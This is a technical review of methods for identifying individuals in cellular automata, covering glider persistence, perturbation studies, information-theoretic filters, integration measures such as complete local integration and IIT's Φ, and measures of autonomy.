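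*An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* studies larger grids statistically. Beer randomly filled grids of 100 by 100 cells, with opposite edges joined, and counted the gliders at each tick. A glider has five live and 17 dead cells and 16 possible shapes, so if each cell starts live with probability p, the expected number of gliders per cell at the start is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷. This is largest at p = 5/22, or about 0.23, where the expected number on the whole grid is roughly 1.2.

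The surrounding cells destroy nearly all of these first gliders at the first tick, and almost all the gliders present afterwards formed from other debris. For starting densities between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders peaks near tick 60 and then falls towards zero over several thousand ticks. Gliders form and are destroyed at nearly equal rates throughout, so both the rise and the fall result from a tiny difference between two large numbers. Gliders remain indefinitely only for starting densities in two narrow ranges near the extremes, where there are enough live cells to make gliders but the grid soon becomes sparse enough for them to travel undisturbed.

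These results require a rule for deciding when gliders at successive ticks are the same glider. Beer's rule is that the later one must lie entirely within the light cone of the earlier one. This makes persistence easy to count, but the rule restricts only the later glider's position and doesn't require that the earlier glider's own processes built it.

### Recovery in other patterns

This test counts a glider as surviving a disturbance only if it immediately turns into another glider shape, so the glider has no time to repair itself. Other researchers have looked for recovery directly by damaging a pattern and waiting to see what it becomes.

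In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) added or killed one or two live cells in a large number of self-maintaining patterns and found that resilience is rare. They compared each result with the original pattern on three measures: whether the two were identical, whether the pattern had grown, and how much the two overlapped. Among patterns that stay still, most reactions ended within two ticks. Patterns that ranked high on one measure rarely ranked high on another, and none was the most resilient to more than one kind of damage. Symmetry didn't help, but patterns with about half their cells live seemed to do better.

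The block can replace a lost cell, but adding a live cell anywhere in the ring around it destroys it. If the new cell is at a corner of the ring, the block becomes a boat, a five-cell pattern that also stays still. The blinker can't recover from losing any of its three cells, because the remaining two die at the next tick.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, modelled damage of this kind. In their model, any cell can flip spontaneously, but so rarely that the grid settles down between flips. They counted the single flips that turn each of the nine most common patterns into something else. There are 25 for the blinker, 28 for the block (the 12 cells in its ring and 16 of the 20 beyond it), and 32 for the glider, averaged over its two forms. A single flip can turn a glider into a block, a boat or a beehive (another still pattern), but no single flip turns any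 of the other eight into a lone glider, though a few produce a glider together with other objects.

Immortality is a stronger kind of survival. A set of patterns is immortal if every flip turns a member into a member of the same set, so that no sequence of single flips can lead to a blank grid or to endless growth. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas started from a block on square grids with joined edges, from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 cells, and followed all the patterns that repeated flips could produce. They found no immortal set except the blank grid. In their view, the most important open question about the model is whether the infinite grid contains an immortal set.

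The exhaustive approach is harder to apply to larger individuals. Gaul has derived viability constraints for Larger than Life automata, including one for a block in a rule whose neighbourhood reaches four cells. For a blinker in a rule that reaches five cells, he found an interaction graph with two shapes and three classes of disturbance. These derivations start from the process network, since trying every surrounding would be infeasible. For example, the six-by-six block under Bosco's rule has 420 cells in the first layer around its ring, which gives 2⁴²⁰ possible surroundings. In all these studies, the researcher chose the pattern first and then asked what it could survive. None of the procedures scans a running grid for patterns with such limits.

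## Filters that separate moving structures from the background

A filter assigns a number to each cell of a cellular automaton at each tick, and a map of these numbers shows where something unusual is happening. A filter needs no description of the pattern in advance, whereas Beer had to choose the glider before he could test it. Researchers have tried most of these filters on elementary cellular automata, which consist of a single row of cells that are either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so a rule must specify the outcome for eight combinations. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

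Rule 54 is a useful test because its background isn't blank. Under this rule, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is live and otherwise keeps its state. A row with every fourth cell live turns into a row with three of every four cells live, then turns back, and after four ticks the original row has returned exactly. Two stretches of this background can be out of step with each other, and the seam between them travels:

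```
tick 0   ...O...O.OOO.OOO.OOO
tick 1   O.OOO.OOO...O...O...
tick 2   .O...O...O.OOO.OOO.O
tick 3   OOO.OOO.OOO...O...O.
tick 4   ...O...O...O.OOO.OOO
```

At tick 0 the seam is at the ninth cell, with one in four cells live to its left and three in four to its right. By tick 4 it has reached the thirteenth cell, so it moves at one cell per tick, the speed of light. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, note that such seams are hard to spot by eye. A good filter should mark the seam but not the background on either side.

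### Scoring a cell by how rare its past is

Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, proposed a score called local statistical complexity. It starts from a cell's past light cone, cut off after a few ticks. Two past light cones belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything in the future light cone:

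l₁ ~ l₂ if P(future | l₁) = P(future | l₂)

These groups, called local causal states, keep all the information in the past that helps predict the future, and no coarser grouping predicts as well. A cell's score is −log₂ P(s), where P(s) is the share of cells in its group s, so cells with rare kinds of past get high scores.

The groups have to be estimated from runs. The program goes through the observed past light cones in random order, comparing what followed each one with what followed the members of each existing group. It adds the cone to the first group that doesn't differ significantly in a statistical test, or starts a new group if there is none. The program never uses the automaton's rule, but it needs plenty of data. In an elementary automaton, a cone that reaches three ticks back can have at most 2⁷ = 128 contents, because the seven cells at its base determine the rest. In the Game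 of Life the base has 49 cells, which allow about 6 × 10¹⁴ contents, though most would never occur.

The background of rule 54 repeats every four cells and every four ticks, which gives 16 positions. A shift of two cells and two ticks also leaves it unchanged, so only eight of these positions differ. Rupe and Crutchfield recovered exactly eight local causal states for the background and another eight for each kind of travelling seam. In a run of pure background, every state has probability 1/8 and every cell scores 3 bits. If the run also contains one kind of seam, and its eight states are equally common, the scores depend on how much of the run the seams fill:

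| Share of cells in seams | Score of a seam cell | Score of a background cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 10% | 6.3 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 50% | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| 80% | 3.3 bits | 5.3 bits |

The seam is the same object in every line of the table, but it stops being surprising once seams are common, and once their frequency passes one half, the background stands out instead. Shalizi and colleagues saw the contrast improve over time in their runs as particles (the usual name for structures that travel through a background) became rarer. They recommend waiting until the early debris has cleared.

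The same program found the particles in both rule 54 and rule 110 without adjustment, although the two rules have entirely different backgrounds. Earlier filters had to be designed for one rule at a time, and one made for rule 54 would give meaningless output on rule 110. The score also distinguished rule 22 from rule 146, whose runs look equally disordered. It showed regions separated by wandering walls in rule 146 but no such structure in rule 22.

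Shalizi and colleagues compared this score with one based on intervention, which they call local sensitivity. They set a small patch of cells to each of its possible configurations, ran the automaton forward, and measured how much of the future changed. Particles in rule 110 stand out under both scores, but the correlation between the scores across all cells is only 0.014. The walls in rule 146 score high on complexity and low on sensitivity because the disordered regions on either side move them.

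The difference also appears in a two-dimensional automaton that fills with rotating spirals. Complexity is highest at the borders between spirals, while sensitivity is lowest there and highest at the spirals' centres. The structures that look important therefore depend on whether the filter measures rarity or influence. Under the parity rule and similar rules, sensitivity is the same everywhere, so the sensitivity filter marks nothing, even if the grid contains many copies of a shape.

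### Structures as breaks in a repeating background

Rarity describes a structure poorly, because two quite different particles can be equally rare. Rupe and Crutchfield therefore discard the rarity score and keep only each cell's label, which is its local causal state. A region is background if its labels repeat when shifted by fixed numbers of cells and ticks. A coherent structure is a connected region of non-background labels with background on both sides at every tick. At each tick, it must lie within the light cone of its position at the previous tick.

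In rule 54 this gives four kinds of structure. One, called α, stands still and repeats every four ticks. Two are seams like the one above, one travelling left and the other right. The fourth, β, forms when a left-going and a right-going seam collide. Some of the seams' labels reappear inside β in their original arrangement, and the background inside β is out of step with the background outside. Rupe and Crutchfield conclude that β is a bound state of the two seams, which a map of rarity scores would not have shown.

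Rule 18 is harder because its background looks random. Every second cell is dead, but the cells in between can be live or dead, so the raw states never settle into a repeating pattern. The labels form a repeating checkerboard, with one label for the cells that must be dead and another for the free cells. The moving structures are places where this checkerboard shifts by one cell. They wander at random and annihilate in pairs.

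Rupe and Crutchfield needed past light cones eight ticks deep to find the structures. Removing the two background labels left some labels that didn't mark structures, so they had to select the labels that were both localised and persistent. They left the explanation for the extra labels to later work. They checked their results against an older method that calculates the background exactly from the rule. The two methods agreed completely on the backgrounds of rules 54 and 18 and largely on the structures.

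In the Game of Life, this definition would exclude the blank grid, which repeats under every shift, and include the block, the blinker and the glider, which break that repetition locally. But whether a pattern counts as an individual then depends on its surroundings. If evenly spaced blocks cover the whole grid, their labels repeat too, so the blocks count as background rather than structures. Removing one block from that grid makes the gap the structure.

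### Storage and transfer

Joseph Lizier, Mikhail Prokopenko and Albert Zomaya started from an old conjecture about computation in cellular automata: still patterns store information, moving ones carry it, and collisions process it. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, define storage as what a cell's own history tells about its next state. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, define transfer as what a neighbour adds to that. With a history of k ticks, the two scores are:

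```
storage  = log₂ [ p(next | last k states) / p(next) ]

transfer = log₂ [ p(next | last k states, neighbour) / p(next | last k states) ]
```

The averages of these scores over all cells are a mutual information and a conditional mutual information. A single cell's score can be negative, which means that the actual outcome was less likely given the history or the neighbour than without it.

In the background of rule 54, some columns alternate between live and dead, and others are live for two ticks and dead for two. With a history length of k = 3, each history that occurs there has only one possible next state, and half of all cells are live. Every cell therefore has log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit of storage, and the information transfer from its neighbours is zero.

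The seam changes this at the eleventh cell, which is dead at ticks 1 and 2 and live at tick 3. In the background, the cell would stay live at tick 4, but here its left neighbour is live, so it dies. Suppose that across the whole run, the history dead, dead, live leads to a dead cell one time in 50. Storage at this cell is then log₂ (0.02 / 0.5) = −4.6 bits. In the background, a cell with this history never has a live left neighbour, so when the left neighbour is live, the cell always dies. Transfer from the left is therefore log₂ (1 / 0.02) = 5.6 bits. Moving structures show up as transfer because a cell's own past doesn't predict their arrival, but the neighbour on the side they come from does.

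Rule 110 behaves the same way. Lizier and colleagues ran it on 10,000 cells and analysed 600 ticks. At one point on a right-moving glider (in one dimension, any moving structure that repeats), the left neighbour transferred 4.7 bits, compared with 0.057 bits at a similar point in the background. The background value is above zero because a neighbour without a glider in it is weak evidence that no glider is coming. When they left the other neighbour out of the calculation, the neighbour on the far side of the glider scored about −2 bits, because it was still part of the undisturbed background and suggested the wrong outcome.

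For still patterns, the useful comparison is between a cell's whole past and its whole future, a quantity called excess entropy:

```
excess entropy = log₂ [ p(past, future) / ( p(past) p(future) ) ]
```

If a cell repeats the same cycle forever, its past determines its future, so its score is −log₂ p(future). In the rule 54 background, the score is 2 bits in the alternating columns and 3 bits in the others. Suppose 1% of cells belong to stationary structures, and these cells all repeat the same four-tick cycle. Each of the cycle's four phases then has a probability of 0.25%, so these cells score 8.6 bits. Lizier and colleagues use "blinker" for any structure that repeats without moving, so the term includes the Game of Life's block as well as its blinker.

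The block shows why storage is a better criterion than persistence. On a settled Game of Life grid, a block cell has up to 5.1 bits of storage, while a cell that is always dead has at most 0.04 bits. Both are equally persistent, but predicting that the dead cell will stay dead takes hardly any information. In a blinker, the middle cell keeps a high score, while the end cells alternate between a high score when live and almost nothing when dead.

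Transfer depends heavily on the history length k. In the rule 54 background with k = 2, a cell that was dead and then live is dead next two times in three. A neighbour's state helps to predict which case will occur, so the background shows up to 0.58 bits of transfer although nothing is moving through it. Lizier and colleagues suggest a history at least one tick shorter than the background's period, which is three ticks for rule 54 and six for rule 110, whose background repeats every seven ticks. Their maps of rule 110 were useless at k = 1, but the gliders became visible at k = 6.

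With a longer history of k = 16, the transfer was concentrated on the leading edges of the moving gliders. A stationary structure that had been visible at k = 6 disappeared from the map because its own past was now enough to predict it. Lizier and colleagues argue that no finite history is strictly correct, because a glider that passed long ago can still affect a cell's later states. But the amount of data limits k. There are 65,536 possible histories of 16 ticks, so a run of 10,000 cells and 600 ticks provides an average of about 90 observations of each.

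High transfer also doesn't imply a structure. The random-looking background of rule 18 shows about 1 bit of transfer at every second cell when the calculation takes the other neighbour into account, and none when it doesn't. In rule 22, Lizier and colleagues measured substantial transfer at many cells but found no coherent pattern in it.

### Integrated information as a single score

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, looked for one quantity that would respond to still structures, moving ones and collisions alike. Integrated information, which comes from a theory of consciousness, is the information that a system's state gives about its own future beyond what its parts give separately. For a system X split into parts M₁ and M₂, with a delay of τ ticks, it is:

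φ = I(X at t−τ ; X at t) − I(M₁ at t−τ ; M₁ at t) − I(M₂ at t−τ ; M₂ at t)

The procedure tries every split into two parts and uses the one with the smallest φ after correcting for very uneven splits. Whether a high φ makes something a whole is a separate question about integration as a criterion for individuals.

The original measure can be negative when the parts carry the same information. In the ensemble with a block in half of the runs, the whole block gives 1 bit about its own future, and so does each half of the block. Subtracting the halves' total from the whole's gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The revised measure adds the duplicated bit back, giving zero.

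Mediano and colleagues ran elementary automata on a row of 10,000 randomly set cells, discarded the first 100 ticks and estimated all probabilities from the next 600. They averaged the revised measure for each rule and grouped the rules by Stephen Wolfram's four classes, which range from rules that settle into a uniform state (class I) to rules that produce complicated localised structures (class IV). Classes III and IV scored far higher than classes I and II but differed little from each other. Class III rules are chaotic and lack the persistent structures of class IV, so a high average doesn't indicate that a rule produces gliders.

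The evidence about individual structures comes from maps of small fragments of rules 54 and 110. Excess entropy was high at still structures, information transfer was high at moving ones, and integrated information was high at both and at collisions. The maps use the original measure of integrated information because defining the revised measure at single points was still an open problem. Mediano and colleagues also take the maps as support for the revised measure, but they had not tested it cell by cell. Its value at a glider is unknown, and the block example shows that the two measures can differ for a still pattern.

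### From a map to individuals

Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) point out in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* that these scores describe single cells, but the probabilities behind them come from the whole system. Biehl's ensemble is a distribution over starting states, whereas the filters usually have only one or a few runs, so they treat every cell at every tick as another sample from one distribution. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2018) warn in *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation* that a single sequence of states has no entropy of its own, and that assigning it one relies on strong, often unstated assumptions.

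If a Game of Life grid contains a single glider, doubling the grid's area with blank space makes every kind of past found only near the glider half as common. This raises the local statistical complexity of cells with those pasts by 1 bit, even though the glider and everything it can touch are unchanged. Scores from different grids are therefore not comparable, and a cut-off chosen for one can fail on another.

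A high score also doesn't show that a structure lasts. In rule 54, most collisions have higher local statistical complexity than the particles involved, because collisions are rarer. But nothing in a collision has to keep its identity for more than a few ticks.

The filters also differ on where a structure ends. Transfer marks the walls in rule 18 as one cell wide, while other filters mark a broader strip. In rule 110, an older filter that scans each row from left to right places part of the right-moving glider three cells to the right of the cells with the highest transfer. Someone still has to choose a filter and a threshold to get an outline from the map.

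Counting objects also requires a rule for joining neighbouring cells. Two blocks with one empty column between them produce a cluster of high scores, which a program could count as one object or two depending on the rule. Two identical gliders far apart get identical scores, and a program would count them as two only because it joins neighbouring cells.

Unlike the scores, Rupe and Crutchfield's definition gives a structure a left and a right edge at each tick and a condition for persisting to the next. But when two seams in rule 54 collide and form β, the new structure lies within the light cones of both, so the condition doesn't determine which of them, if either, has survived. Deciding this requires a rule for following a structure through collisions, which none of these filters includes.

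## Integration and the dependence of parts on one another

The filters score cells one at a time, so someone still has to decide which cells belong together. Measures of integration instead score a group of cells, based on the idea that a group forms a whole if its parts, taken separately, account for less than the group does.

The simplest version, total correlation, extends mutual information to any number of cells. It is the sum of the cells' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. Cassiano and Barbosa (2014), in *Information Integration in Elementary Cellular Automata*, calculated it for automata that had run for a long time from random starting rows. Some rules, particularly in Wolfram's classes II and III, produced the maximum possible total correlation or close to it. The result is an average over the long-run states of a whole row, so it describes a rule and can't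 be used to identify a pattern within a run.

### Effective and excess information

Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, defined integration for one particular outcome. He takes a group of cells at an earlier tick and a group at a later tick, sets the earlier cells to every possible combination equally often, and lets the rule run. Effective information measures how far the later state narrows down the earlier one. Without chance or outside inputs, it is:

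```
effective information = log₂ ( possible earlier states / earlier states that lead to the later state )
```

For a single Game of Life cell, 140 of the 512 possible neighbourhoods make the cell live at the next step and 372 make it dead. Finding the cell live gives log₂(512/140) ≈ 1.9 bits of information about the earlier neighbourhood, and finding it dead gives about 0.5 bits. Because the experimenter sets the earlier cells by hand, these values don't depend on how often each state occurs in an ensemble.

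To get the excess information, Balduzzi splits the earlier cells into two parts and subtracts what each part gives on its own:

```
excess information = ei(whole) − [ ei(part 1) + ei(part 2) ]
```

When he scores one part, he treats the cells outside it as random noise. He tries every split into two parts, corrects for uneven splits, and keeps the weakest split.

The parity rule gives the simplest positive score. A cell's four edge neighbours have 16 possible states, of which eight make the cell live, so finding it live gives 1 bit of information about them. It gives no information about one or two of the neighbours alone, because live and dead are equally likely when the other neighbours are treated as noise. The excess information is therefore 1 bit, and it is the same if the cell is dead. The same symmetry holds for larger groups, so the score depends only on which cells are in the group,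 and a glider shape and a blank square covering the same cells get the same score.

### Gliders and blank grid

In the Game of Life, Balduzzi placed a glider in a three-by-three window and moved a second window of the same size over the grid as it had been 20 ticks earlier. The cells in between followed the rule. Effective information peaked where the earlier window lay on the glider's path, five cells back along the diagonal. It was zero where the earlier window was too far away or too close to affect the later one. The measure links a glider to its own past, which the filters don't do, but the experimenter first had to put a glider in the later window.

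A window also has fewer distinct effects on another window the further apart they are. A three-by-three window has 512 possible states. Balduzzi grouped together the states that had the same effect on a second window further along the diagonal, and the number of groups fell roughly exponentially with distance until it reached five. Four of these groups correspond to the four phases of a glider heading for the second window. The fifth contains the states from which nothing reaches the second window, so they have the same effect as a blank grid.

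Excess information distinguishes groups of cells that belong together from groups that don't. Balduzzi found that it was 0 for a group combining cells from two distant squares, negative for a patch of blank grid, where the cells largely duplicate one another, and positive for gliders. For gliders, it was highest when the later window was shifted from the earlier one in the direction of travel.

A group made of pieces that don't interact can't score above 0. Two gliders a thousand columns apart therefore can't form one individual over a few ticks, even if they always appear together. For the two blocks with one empty column between them, whether this argument applies depends on which cells the group includes. If it includes only the eight live cells, none of its later cells depends on both blocks, so the pair also scores 0 or less. If it also includes the dead cells in the gap, which touch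 both blocks, the argument no longer applies.

Balduzzi turned these results into a provisional definition of emergence, based on a small number of examples. To be emergent, a group must have positive excess information with respect to both the cells that affect it and the cells it affects, and its excess information must be at least as high as that of neighbouring choices of group.

### Patterns at rest

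Balduzzi also tested Hopfield networks, simple models of memory. Each cell responds to all the others, and the network settles into one of a few stored states, called attractors. He connected two networks of eight cells so that the first could influence the second, and started them in different conditions. The first settled into an attractor and then pushed the second out of its attractor. Excess information was negative for every resting attractor. Larger integrated groups, of five cells, appeared only while the first network was pushing the second.

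A block in the Game of Life is also a state at rest, so its excess information might be negative too. Balduzzi did not test the block or any other still pattern, but the block is small enough to work out by hand if the cells around it stay dead. Each of its four cells is then live at the next tick exactly when at least three of the four are live now. Five of the 16 possible earlier states lead to a full block, so the whole block gives log₂ (16 / 5) = 1.7 bits. The weakest split separates one cell from the other three. The single cell gives 1.0 bits and the other three give 2.1 bits, so the excess information is about −1.4 bits.

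The parts do so well because all four later cells respond to the same condition. The definition gives each later cell its own independent noise, so four live cells count as four separate pieces of evidence that the part was live. A blank two-by-two square in the same setting scores about −0.8 bits, so the block is even more redundant than empty space. These figures depend on the choice of group and surroundings. A group that includes the block's ring might score differently, and the test that gave gliders a positive score used random noise as the surroundings. But a measure that gives higher scores when cells do different things is an unpromising way to find an object that survives because its cells all do the same thing.

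### Parts that make one another more probable

Biehl and colleagues start from a different requirement, which is that every part of an individual should make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble exists for a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes. Finding one half therefore makes the other half much more likely. To measure this for a pattern, they divide it into parts and compare the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

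```
specific local integration = log₂ [ p(whole) / ( p(part 1) × p(part 2) × ... ) ]

complete local integration = the smallest specific local integration over all ways of splitting the pattern
```

A split can have any number of parts and can cut through time as well as space. A pattern whose complete score is positive counts as an entity. Biehl later bases definitions of action and perception on these entities.

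Two cells score 1 bit if each is live half the time and they always agree, as any two cells of a block do when the block appears in half the runs. Two independent cells score 0 bits. The score can also be negative. If two parts occur together half the time and each occurs without the other a quarter of the time, each part has probability 3/4 and the score is log₂ (0.5 / 0.5625) = −0.17 bits.

Complete local integration is highest when no part of a pattern ever occurs without the rest, and it then equals log₂(1/q), where q is the pattern's probability. If a block occupies a certain spot in half of all runs and the spot is blank in the others, the block and the blank spot each score 1 bit. If the block is there in only 1% of runs, it scores 6.6 bits and the blank spot scores 0.01 bits. Cells that are dead in every run score 0. As with the filters, rarity strongly affects the score.

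The ensemble alone can make separate patterns count as one individual. Suppose two distant gliders are both present in half the runs and both absent in the rest. The pair then scores 1 bit and counts as an entity, although neither glider can affect the other. If they appear independently, the pair scores 0. Balduzzi's measure avoids this problem because it sets the cells directly, which breaks any correlation that comes only from the starting states.

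The shape of a pattern also does not matter in itself. If each cell of the starting grid is set by an independent coin flip, a glider at the first tick scores 0, like any other arrangement of those cells. Dependence between parts of a pattern can come only from the rule, which links each tick to the next.

The measure's main attraction is that it treats parts at different times the same way as parts in different places. It could in principle settle the case of the colliding gliders, and it needs no convention like Beer's for a block that regrows a lost cell, because the later stages of an entity don't have to resemble the earlier ones. But it doesn't settle every question of this kind. If a blinker occupies a spot in half the runs and the spot is blank in the others, a single phase and the whole cycle both score 1 bit, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

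### Why the entities overlap

Biehl and colleagues worked out every entity in two toy systems. The simpler one has two cells that never change, observed for three ticks. Each cell starts live with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so four runs are possible. In every run they found eight entities, each with 1 bit of integration. Four come from each cell: its history over all three ticks and the three pairs of ticks within that history. One pair is the first and third ticks, so that entity has a gap at the second tick. No entity includes both cells, which is correct because the cells are independent.

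In the other system, noise acts on the two cells jointly. At each tick, their combined state has a 97% chance of staying the same and a 1% chance of changing to each of the other three states. In a run where nothing changes, the original eight entities remain by far the strongest, but weak new ones appear that include both cells. One cell keeping its state from one tick to the next scores 0.97 bits. Both cells keeping their states scores 0.014 bits, because each cell is slightly more likely to stay unchanged when the other does. Some entities pass from one cell to the other between ticks, as a moving individual would have to.

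The criterion tests each pattern separately, and part of an integrated pattern can be integrated too, so the entities overlap and don't divide a run into separate things. A theorem by Biehl and colleagues partly makes up for this. It concerns all the ways of dividing the whole run into groups, each scored by its specific local integration. If we discard every division that has a finer version scoring as low or lower, then every group in the remaining divisions is either a single cell at a single tick or an entity, and every entity appears in at least one of those divisions.

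In the system without noise, the lowest score is 0 bits, and the only division remaining at that level is into the two cells' histories. Most people would surely choose this division. But at 1 bit, six divisions tie, because it makes no difference which of the six variables is split off from its history. There is no rule for choosing a level or breaking the ties. Biehl and colleagues suggest that the levels might correspond to individuals within individuals, such as the cells of an animal, but they consider their examples too simple to support this.

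### The border rule of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, has a rule against overlaps. A set of elements counts only if it has more integrated information than any set it overlaps with, so several sets can count at once if they don't overlap. The theory calls this requirement exclusion, and *What caused what?* (2017) presents it alongside the requirements of information and integration.

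The argument for exclusion starts from conscious experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory takes it as obvious that every experience has borders, and infers that any conscious system must have a corresponding physical property. This gives no reason to expect that individuals in a cellular automaton can't overlap. Anyone who applies exclusion there needs a separate argument, for example that a count of individuals should not include the same cells twice.

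The theory's measure, Φ, is based on intervention, unlike the version that Mediano and colleagues used as a filter for single cells. Calculating it involves putting the system into every possible state and recording what each state leads to. The connections across a split are then replaced with noise to measure how much this changes the causes and effects that the system's parts specify. Φ is the amount of change for the split that makes the least difference. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a later version, the score is the smaller of two values, one for causes and one for effects.

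In *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2015), Albantakis and Tononi applied the 2014 version of the theory to elementary automata on rings of three to seven cells. Under rule 204, each cell keeps its own state and ignores its neighbours, so splitting the ring makes no difference and Φ is 0. A pattern can therefore last forever without integration. Rules that settle into a uniform state had low or zero Φ. Chaotic rules had the highest values, and rules that produce complicated localised structures were in the middle to upper range. As with the averages that Mediano and colleagues calculated, a high value doesn't indicate that a rule produces gliders.

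Rule 90 is a one-dimensional relative of the parity rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbours is live. A single cell's state gives no information about the future, but the states of a cell's two neighbours together determine its next state. On rings with an odd number of cells, Φ is high. The parity rule copies every shape, so this is another case in which strong integration has little to do with any particular shape.

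Φ differs most clearly from the other measures in how it treats blank cells. Under rule 106, a ring of five dead cells stays dead forever, yet Albantakis and Tononi found that its Φ is high. They consider this a strength of the theory, which describes what a system is rather than what it is doing. Intervening on the cells shows that they would respond to one another if their states were different. But this is a serious problem for someone looking for individuals on a grid, because all the cells follow the same rule and have the same connections, and a glider differs from its background only in the states of its cells.

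The border rule may also select far too large a set. For several rules with complex or chaotic behaviour, Φ rose almost exponentially as the ring grew from three to seven cells. If the same happened in the Game of Life, the most integrated set might be the entire grid, and the border rule would then exclude every glider on it. Nobody can check this directly, because calculating Φ for a grid large enough to hold a glider takes too much computation. Even on the small rings, Albantakis and Tononi calculated Φ for only a sample of states, such as six of the 32 on a ring of five cells.

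Biehl and colleagues also objected in 2016 that the theory finds a set of elements at one moment but doesn't explain how sets at successive moments belong together. Biehl adds that the theory was designed for networks such as brains, and so for the inside of an agent, not for finding agents in a world that contains them.

### The cost of trying every split

All these measures require finding the weakest split, and the number of possible splits grows extremely fast with the number of cells. Nine cells, enough for a glider at one tick, can be divided into groups in 21,147 ways, and 25 cells in about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, counting the case where all the cells stay together. There are far fewer splits into exactly two parts, 255 for nine cells and about 16.8 million for 25, which is why Balduzzi used only those.

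Checking only two-way splits can give the wrong answer for complete local integration. Suppose a pattern has three parts that each occur in 50% of runs. Any two of them occur together in 22% of runs, and all three occur together in 12%. Every split into two parts gives a positive score, since 0.12 is greater than 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11. But the split into three gives a negative one, since 0.12 is less than 0.5³ = 0.125. A program using this shortcut would report the pattern as an entity, though it does not qualify under the full definition.

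In 2016, Biehl and colleagues tested their idea on ticks 8 to 10 of the Game of Life, on a four-by-four grid with opposite edges joined. They took a different shortcut, calculating only the score for the finest split, in which every cell at every tick is a separate part. A positive score for this split is necessary for an entity but not sufficient. The blank grid scored 4.9, and the two highest-scoring histories of the whole grid scored 81.9 and 85.4.

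Biehl and colleagues also chose a run with a moving pattern and searched for the best selection of 14 cells at each tick. The best selection scored 54.4, and its cells changed from tick to tick. When they shifted the starting state down by one cell, the original selection scored only 39.8, while the selection shifted down by one cell scored 54.4 again. The two scores of 54.4 are equal because the grid is symmetric, but the drop to 39.8 shows that the measure follows the pattern and not a fixed set of cells. Biehl and colleagues called the results inconclusive. On such a small grid, every cell is at most two steps from every other, so there is hardly any room for an object with surroundings.

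The method could not handle larger grids. Biehl and colleagues estimated in 2017 that storing the probability of every possible history of a seven-by-seven grid over three ticks would take about 10³⁰ petabytes. This overstates the difficulty for the Game of Life, where the first tick determines the other two. Only 2⁴⁹ histories can occur, so storing their probabilities the same way would take about two petabytes. The number of partitions is the harder limit, because the 147 variables can be partitioned in far more ways than any program could try.

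For this reason, Biehl and colleagues could not calculate whether the block, the blinker or the glider is an entity, and they expect more from mathematical proofs than from computation. For example, their proof about patterns whose parts never occur apart gives the score of such a pattern at any size, without testing any of the ways to split it.

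## Autonomy and the information a system carries forward

A group of cells can be highly integrated and still be controlled by the cells around it. Measures of autonomy therefore compare a system with its surroundings rather than with its own parts. They divide the world into a system S and an environment E, and quantify how much of the system's next state, S', comes from S.

Together, S and E carry I(S,E;S') bits about the next state. The algebra of mutual information allows two ways of splitting this total:

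```
I(S,E;S') = I(S;S') + I(E;S'|S)
          = I(E;S') + I(S;S'|E)
```

The first line assigns everything that the system's present state predicts to the system, and the remainder to the environment. The second line assigns everything that the environment's present state predicts to the environment, and the remainder to the system. The system's share differs between the two lines when S and E overlap in what they predict, or predict something only in combination.

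### Four one-bit systems

Suppose S and E are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. In all four cases below, S and E together determine S', so the total is 1 bit.

```

I(S;S')   I(S;S'|E)   I(E;S'|S)
S copies itself                            1          1           0
S copies an independent E                  0          0           1
S' is the exclusive-or of S and E          0          1           1
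S and E always equal, S copies itself      1          0           0
```

The first two cases are uncontroversial. In the exclusive-or case, S' is 1 exactly when S and E differ, so neither bit alone gives any information about S', and the same bit is counted in both conditional terms. In the last case, S predicts its own next state perfectly, but so does E, so S adds no information once E is known.

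These two cases show why no single term can be called autonomy. I(S;S') is zero for the exclusive-or, although changing S always changes S'. I(S;S'|E) is zero for a system that keeps its own state without help, because the environment happens to match that state.

### Conditioning on the environment's past

*Autonomy* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008) proposes two measures for different situations. The main one, I(S;S'|E), with E extended to cover the environment's history, works when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't combine as in an exclusive-or. When the system fully controls its environment, the paper recommends ignoring the environment's history and using I(S;S'). Most interesting systems lie between these cases, and there we can't tell from the observed correlations whether the system or the environment produced them.

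The length of the history also matters. Suppose a system stores a bit that the environment sent ten ticks ago, and the environment's later signals are unrelated to it. Conditioning on the environment's last state leaves the system with 1 bit of autonomy, while conditioning on its last ten states leaves none. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger 2009), a short research report on the same work, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. With a long enough history, no memory that came from outside counts toward autonomy. This seems harsh, since remembering is one of the main ways a system becomes independent of its present surroundings.

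### Setting the system by hand

In a fifth case, S and E are again always equal, but S copies E while E keeps its own value. The three terms are 1, 0 and 0, the same as when S copies itself, although S now contributes nothing to its own future. Observation alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

Bertschinger and colleagues therefore defined a causal version for systems whose interactions are known. An experimenter sets S by hand, using each value as often as it naturally occurs, and measures how much S' depends on the setting. The result is 1 bit if S copies itself and 0 bits if it copies E.

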